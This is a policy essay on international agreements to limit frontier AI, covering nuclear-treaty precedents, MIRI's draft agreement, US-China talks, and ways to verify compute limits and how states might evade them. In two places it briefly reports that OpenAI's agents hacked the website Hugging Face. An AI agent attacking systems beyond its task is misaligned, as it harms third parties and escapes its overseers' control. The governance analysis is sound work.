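The NPT, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, relies more on benefits. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today, nine do. The NPT is only part of the reason, since American security guarantees and threats also persuaded several governments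 to stop pursuing nuclear weapons.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted India from a rule that had barred most civilian nuclear trade with it. India got one of the main benefits of membership while keeping its bombs. A coalition against superintelligence would be similarly tempted to make exceptions for a large market or a useful ally.

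### North Korea's withdrawal and other exits

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and built up its nuclear programme as a member. The treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal with one day to go. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, since it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993.

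The UN Security Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea until 2006, the year the country first tested a nuclear weapon. Many governments still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as valid, but the country still has nuclear weapons. However, no other member had left the NPT by mid-2026, so the damage to the treaty was smaller than it might have been.

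The rules for leaving vary widely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties, including these:

| Treaty | Notice a member must give | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
| Biological weapons | 3 months | Nobody |
| Anti-ballistic missiles | 6 months | United States, in 2002 |
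| Paris Agreement on climate | 1 year, after 3 years in force | United States, twice |
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year, after 4 years of obligations | Nobody |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, after a minimum term of about 14 | Japan, which gave notice in 1934 |

A long notice period for withdrawal gives other members time to respond, but it does not make a country keep its promises while it remains in the treaty. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty without ever leaving it. A right to leave can make governments more willing to join, especially when they expect their view of the danger to change.

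### How MIRI's draft agreement treats non-members

The most detailed proposal for dealing with AI holdouts is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a developer could not quickly exceed the training limit with an unmonitored cluster within the size limit.

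Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect nearly all other countries to join once the two leaders have. MIRI's draft combines several of the tools from earlier treaties:

- Members get supervised access to the coalition's compute for beneficial uses. Poorer members also get technical help and pay less towards monitoring.
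- Non-members can't buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, and can't sell AI services to them.
- Citizens of member countries may not fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere. Researchers who move to a non-member to continue it risk arrest.
- Any country that moves towards superintelligence faces sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware, whether or not it has joined.
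- A member that leaves has 12 months to help put its large chip clusters and other dangerous assets out of use. It can still face the same penalties afterwards.

The 12-month rule is meant to stop a country from doing what North Korea did, which was to develop a capability as a member and then leave and keep it. The rule would work on a small country that depends on the coalition's chips. But the United States or China could refuse to give anything up, and no other member would be strong enough to make them.

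MIRI's plan also has a legal difficulty. A treaty does not bind a country that hasn't consented to it, and the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Members may refuse to trade with a holdout, but seizing its hardware would require one of these justifications. American and Chinese leadership would help in the Security Council, where both have a veto, but Russia, Britain or France could still veto approval.

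Chip denial would have to be very thorough, because about 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in a month. Countries other than the United States, China, the EU members, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Singapore have roughly 1.6 million H100-equivalents between them. MIRI responds that chips wear out, and that a country without new ones would need many years of research to make up for the shortage with better methods. A run of 10^24 operations is also small by today's standards, so a holdout that broke the limit with a run of that size would still be far behind the present frontier.

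MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can respond to countries that defy it. Sanctions badly damaged North Korea's economy but did not prevent it from building nuclear weapons. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a coalition can punish a holdout than that it can stop one. The world has lived with that failure for 20 years, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, one similar failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

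### How an agreement on AI should end

Governments may hesitate to join an agreement if they don't know when it will end. None of the treaties in Finke's review names a goal that would end the treaty once members reached it. They mostly deal with members who want to leave early.

Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the compute used in training. They could relax the agreement by raising the cap in steps, but it is difficult to choose a condition for doing so that both reflects the real danger and is easy to verify. A fixed end date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies that expect the limits to lapse can prepare to speed up. A condition based on progress in safety research reflects the danger better, but experts from different countries may disagree about whether researchers have made enough progress.

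Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement under which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or end it. The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed governments to research on the ozone layer and left the limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. AI develops much faster than ozone loss, so Finke would put the limits in place from the start and postpone only the terms for lifting them.

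A member could leave earlier with four months' notice if something extraordinary happened, such as a non-member acquiring enough chips to match the leaders. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so the remaining members would have time to build one too before the holdout overtook them. If no non-member could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out.

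A four-month notice period protects members better against a holdout than against each other. A government planning to leave could buy land, arrange power and recruit staff before giving notice, while the others would start preparing only after receiving it. MIRI's 12-month notice period and its rule on dismantling would reduce that advantage but make the agreement harder for a superpower to accept.

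### The United States and the UN's AI bodies

The United States, the leading developer, has already stayed outside a much weaker arrangement. When it refused to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry. Britain also refused, but complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

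Later that year the UN General Assembly created two bodies with no regulatory power. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research on AI's benefits and risks, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss how to govern AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay cast the votes against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the two bodies "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

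In June the State Department offered an alternative. Under Secretary Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit in Washington and urged free-market countries to work together on innovation (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

The UN bodies continued their work despite American opposition. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's first assessment, published on 1 July, which covered subjects from security to child safety. One of the panel's co-chairs, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva a few days later and will meet again in New York in May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026),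 the panel also examined an American company in September, describing how OpenAI's agents had hacked the website Hugging Face.

American companies have also been more willing to take part than their government. On 23 September, Amodei and Sam Altman asked the Security Council for international safeguards. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the same meeting that fears about control were no reason to pause AI or create new global structures, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Britain had moved away from the American position since Paris. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said it would seek a single set of safety standards when it led the G20 in 2027.

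China has used US reluctance to present itself as the more cooperative power. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position. In July 2025, China also proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai.

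But China has not taken over the UN process. The panel's experts serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue. China's requests have been fairly modest. Its representative asked the panel to focus on helping countries build their AI capacity, and its ambassador promoted open-source models at the Security Council, which also help Chinese companies.

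By late 2026 the broad agreement of February had weakened. On 25 November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union. The UN counted 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), but Kommersant reported 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, reported that it supported both the panel and the Dialogue. Many governments that had voted for the panel in February must have opposed this text or abstained, so they probably objected to the wording or the sponsors. The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

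As of early December, the United States remains outside the consensus on both bodies, which are still working but have no authority over frontier development. They can work without American support because they mostly share information, which is a coordination problem in Barrett's terms. A binding limit on frontier AI would lose most of its effect if the country with most of the compute refused it.

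### The influence of a country that abstains from development

A country that stops building frontier AI can still join an international agreement on it, but it may have less say in the rules. Some international bodies give more power to countries that are active in the technology or place they govern. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. Under the Antarctic Treaty, countries that joined after the original signatories can take part in decisions only while they carry out substantial research there. MIRI's draft begins with a council of two, the United States and China, and leaves open adding countries with significant power or leverage over AI. An abstaining country without chips or chipmaking equipment might never get a seat.

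A country that abstained from developing frontier AI could keep its market power if its people went on using foreign AI. The EU has few frontier developers, but its AI Act covers foreign companies that sell there. McBride and Thierer call the spread of such rules the "Brussels Effect" and point out that some companies have responded by withholding models from Europeans. The EU's influence therefore depends on companies wanting its customers more than they dislike its rules. A country that also banned the use of AI would lose this influence because it would have no customers to offer.

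Renouncing a technology can also make a country more credible. After South Africa destroyed its bombs, it helped broker the 1995 deal that extended the NPT indefinitely. It could ask both nuclear and non-nuclear countries to compromise because it had given up weapons of its own. Sweden, which also gave up a weapons programme, became a leader in detecting other countries' nuclear tests. Its scientists helped design the worldwide network that now monitors nuclear explosions, and the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix ran the IAEA for 16 years.

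Both countries had expertise as well as a record of restraint. Restraint alone has achieved less. Countries that abstain can agree on strict rules among themselves, but countries with the technology can ignore them. Austria, which rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, helped lead the campaign for the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The treaty has 95 signatories, but no country with nuclear weapons has signed it.

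Small countries already convene international talks on AI. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that created the UN panel and Dialogue, and South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the next Dialogue, as EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026) reported. None of them had to renounce frontier AI to get the role. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that such a forum gets its legitimacy from including every country, but that this also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept.

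A superpower that abstained would start from a stronger position. The United States would still control much of the chip supply, and its engineers would know what a frontier training run looks like, much as South Africa's scientists knew how to build a bomb. That knowledge would be out of date within a year or two if Chinese developers kept advancing.

An inspector also needs access. Britain has little compute, yet its AI Security Institute has become one of the most respected testers of frontier models. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without the institute testing it. IAEA inspectors have more secure access because the countries they visit have agreed by treaty to let them in. Without similar rights, an abstaining country that hoped to serve as a neutral inspector would depend on the goodwill of the developers it inspected.

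## What are the prospects for an agreement under which no country has to stop alone?

If the United States and China stopped together, neither would gain on the other. The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and began a new dialogue in September 2026, but their announcements since then concern accidents and military use. Neither has publicly offered to limit frontier development.

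### The dialogue and the incident channel

In New York, US Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first talks on AI within the two countries' trade negotiations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Trump then hosted Xi at the White House on 24 September, and they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents.

The two governments described the agreement in nearly the same words, except for the name of the dialogue. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced an "AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both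 leaders had agreed to use that term, though the Chinese text does not use it. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not mean that the talks are about AI that greatly exceeds human experts.

Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

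The channel's usefulness would depend on the definition. When OpenAI's agents hacked the website Hugging Face in July, they attacked an American company. Washington would have had to warn Beijing under a rule that covered any loss of control over a model, but not under one that covered only attacks on the other country. A government also has a reason to delay a warning, because the warning tells a rival what the model can do.

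A Chinese negotiator told 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and that China and the United States planned to take up specific issues in November. The account's article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed three topics: how to grade risks, how to report incidents, and how to involve more countries. It called for reporting rules that cover deadlines, the information to share and the consequences of failing to report. It also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought the state could try out cooperation with China before the federal government was ready.

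### What came out of the November meeting

China had said the next exchange would take place in November. On 8 October, a reporter asked a foreign ministry spokesperson when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026) reported that the spokesperson referred the reporter to the responsible department. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

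Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a narrower wording that would leave much room for automated weapons in smaller engagements. The broader version would go well beyond the principle on nuclear weapons that both countries endorsed in 2024.

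China's account was vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue or an exchange of testing methods. The result Bessent announced is therefore a promise about how armed forces will use AI. It would not slow AI development, and the other side would find it very hard to check.

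The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year. The September summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). However, this year's AI talks began inside the trade negotiations and have the same leaders, so a quarrel over tariffs or minerals could interrupt them.

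### Calls for a joint slowdown

In July 2026, AI company employees asked for much more when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for an international effort that could slow the whole field. The Decoder described the letter's main concern as automated research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones.

Amodei and Altman, who head two leading laboratories, took similar appeals to the UN in September. Amodei now supports a pause if China joins it.

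These calls carry some weight because they come from people who see the strongest models first and would lose money by slowing down. But a freeze agreed today would also preserve the current ranking of companies, with the Americans in front. Amodei's September essay makes this harder for China to overlook because it combines a slower pace with tighter controls on chips, so China would be accepting both a limit on its models and a disadvantage in hardware.

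The White House has rejected anything close to a binding limit. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. That month, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

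### China's stated positions

Chinese officials support talks on AI and object to groups that exclude China. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue its dialogue with the United States and wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi said Xi and Trump had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

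In November the United States signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Asked about it, Mao Ning of China's foreign ministry said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles (China News Service, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

These statements leave open whether China would accept a limit on training runs. "Human control" could mean a person approving a missile strike, a developer being able to switch a model off, or a ban on building systems that nobody could switch off. Xi has not publicly said which he means. American negotiators could find out by proposing a specific limit in private, but the Trump administration does not want one, so nobody has tested Bessent's claim that China would never pause.

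Chips are the most obvious obstacle. The United States announced its new restrictions on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts told CNA that they would test a fragile truce (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chips and export controls remained in dispute after the meeting. A proposal to limit compute looks to China much like the controls it already opposes. The United States would see lifting those controls before a limit was in force as giving up its main leverage. The two countries could get around this by agreeing that the United States will relax the controls in stages as inspectors confirm that China is observing the limit.

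### Counting chips and finding data centres

Suppose the two countries agreed to ban training runs above 10^26 operations. Inspectors would start by counting chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. New chips are fairly easy to count because TSMC makes most of them. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and later check that it was where its owner had declared.

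Chips can help prove their location. A trusted computer sends the chip a puzzle that can be answered only with that chip's secret key, then times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds can be no more than 500 kilometres away. Relaying the puzzle to a more distant chip would make the answer slower. The method fails if somebody extracts the key, and it can't find a chip that is switched off.

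The chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. About 8,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a year. To rule out a secret year-long run of that size, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.05% of the world's AI compute. SemiAnalysis estimates that China has smuggled chips equivalent to at least a million H100s, more than 100 times what such a run would need. China would have to declare those chips, and the United States would probably have to promise not to punish the companies that bought them.

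Satellites can help find undeclared data centres. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and gives off the same amount of heat. But a site with 1,000 of them draws only 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary warehouse. Eight such sites could complete the year-long run if their operators could link them efficiently. Electricity records, customs data and informants would be more useful than satellites for finding sites this small.

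### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are computing, since the same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. At random moments, each chip records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the weights but can later prove what they were.
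2. The developer keeps the training data, the code and regular copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick some fingerprints and ask the developer to show which part of which training run produced them.
4. They rerun that part on a computer both sides trust and check that the results match.

A chip that had worked on a secret model would hold a fingerprint that the developer could not explain, and inspectors would need relatively few checks to find one. If a fraction q of all chip time went to secret work, n random checks would find some of it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. A secret run of 10^26 operations would use about 0.5% of a year's work by China's known chips, so about 600 checks would give a 95% chance of catching it.

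The calculation assumes that the chips record accurately, which is hard to guarantee when their owner controls the building and can open the machines. The developer's rerun may also differ slightly from the original, because rounding errors depend on the order of operations. Inspectors would have to allow for small differences, and a cheater might hide something within them.

Secrecy creates another difficulty, because neither country would let the other's inspectors copy its best model. The rerun could take place at the developer's site, on a sealed computer that reports only whether the results matched. Nuclear inspectors have developed similar devices that can confirm an object is a warhead without revealing its design. But each government would still have to trust that the other had not built a hidden channel into the computer.

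A simpler method is to measure how much data moves between chips. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange large updates, whereas a model answering customers can run on a small group of chips. Inspectors could attach meters to the cables or limit how fast they carry data. This would have worked better when most training consisted of predicting text. Newer training methods have the model generate huge numbers of answers, and from outside much of this activity looks like serving customers.

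*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance. Some use security features in the chips, some use separate monitoring devices, and the rest rely on people, for example through interviews and whistleblower protections. A cheater would have to defeat all six at once. Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale development with these methods, but that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the tools.

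### Automated research and the speed of detection

A limit on large training runs would not stop automated research, which is what worried the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. AI agents could run thousands of experiments far below the limit, looking for methods that train a stronger model with less compute. Inspectors could cap the share of compute that a company spends on its own experiments and check compliance by sampling the agents' records. But they could not easily tell an agent improving a search engine from one improving the next frontier model. A better training method may also fill only a few pages, which a company could keep secret until the agreement ended.

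However, inspectors have some time to catch violations. Suppose both countries stop while the United States leads by seven months, and China secretly continues at its usual pace. If inspectors discover this after three months and the United States resumes immediately, it is still four months ahead, but if they take a year, it has lost the lead. Under these assumptions, the United States can tolerate any delay in detection shorter than its lead.

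China has no such margin, because three months of cheating by the United States would extend its lead from seven months to ten. China would therefore have good reason to demand faster and more intrusive inspections than the United States needs, even though the Chinese government is the more secretive of the two.

### How the window could close

The spread of chips and the automation of AI research, the two changes that *The Closing Window* warned about in August 2026, would each weaken verification in a different way.

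As chips spread, inspectors have to cover more sites and more governments have to agree. Better methods add to the problem by reducing the number of chips a developer needs. If the required compute halved each year, a project that takes 8,000 H100s for a year today would need only 1,000 in three years, and inspectors would have to find a much smaller site.

Automating AI research shortens the time governments have to reach and enforce an agreement. If AI agents did seven months of present-day research in one month, the seven-month American lead would shrink to one month, and inspectors would have to detect cheating within weeks. Companies with fewer human researchers would also have fewer potential whistleblowers. Governments might no longer be able to respond by the time the danger was obvious enough to persuade them.

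One reply is that the chance of reaching an agreement may not shrink so steadily. Chip production is still highly concentrated, and old chips wear out, so an agreement on new chips would cover most of the world's compute within a few years. Political will has also grown as AI has become more capable, and the July hacks increased it more than years of warnings had. Governments that acted very early might choose the wrong limits and discredit the idea. Amodei similarly argued that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little.

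These replies justify waiting to fix the exact limit, but not waiting to count the chips. If compute keeps growing at its present rate, a registry that began in 2026 could cover most of the chips in use by 2028, while one that began in 2028 would start with far more untracked chips.

### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg regard AI arms control as a disastrous mistake. The best argument for their view is that an agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China. An American company that broke the limit would have to hide it from journalists, courts, shareholders and its own staff, while a secret Chinese state project would face much less scrutiny. The Soviet Union exploited a similar imbalance when it expanded its biological weapons programme for years under a treaty that banned it.

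AI also has civilian uses that most weapons lack. The superpowers could scrap missiles without depriving hospitals or factories of anything, but a limit on frontier AI could delay new medicines and weaken companies' defences against cyberattacks, including those by criminals who use open-weight models and would ignore any treaty. Inspections would bring foreign experts into the data centres that hold a country's most valuable software. If the agreement failed, a country that had kept its promise would find out only after it had fallen behind.

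The biological weapons treaty is weak evidence against an inspected agreement because it had no inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a better test. American and Soviet inspectors each kept permanent watch at the gates of a missile factory in the other's country, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Critics can cite this treaty too, because the United States later accused Russia of secretly testing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019, though by then the agreement had lasted more than 30 years.

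The loss of benefits is a stronger objection to a long halt than to a short one. Under a training limit, people could keep using existing models, including for cyber defence, and would go without only the improvements. Someone who thinks developers will probably keep control of superintelligence will consider that loss too great, while someone who sees even a 10% chance of extinction will consider it worth accepting. Inspections can reduce the risk of cheating, but they can't settle that disagreement.

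### What is in place and what a state can do now

Some conditions for an agreement already exist. The two governments whose companies do nearly all the frontier work are talking, their leaders both say that humans should stay in control, and a handful of companies still make the essential chips. However, the governments have no common definition of a dangerous system and no tested way to inspect each other's data centres. Because they are also in a dispute over chips, any limit on compute looks like an attempt to gain an advantage in it. Most importantly, neither government has offered to accept a limit. Better inspection tools would not change that, though a government willing to accept a limit could do little without them.

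A state can prepare for an agreement without first halting its own AI development. It could register the chips on its territory, require developers to report large training runs, protect employees who report violations, and pass a law that lets it order a halt at short notice. It could also test Shavit's method on its own data centres and invite foreign experts to try to evade it. The United States has the most chips to practise on, but a middle power could do much of this work. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, and China might be more willing to accept verification tools developed in a country with little AI of its own.

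Scientists worked on how to verify a nuclear test ban while the tests continued. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, seismologists from several countries began designing a network to detect underground explosions, and they held worldwide trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. American scientists from a private organisation installed seismometers near the main Soviet test site in 1986, although the Reagan administration had refused to stop testing. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. That experience helped them agree on how to verify the treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests, which came into force in 1990.
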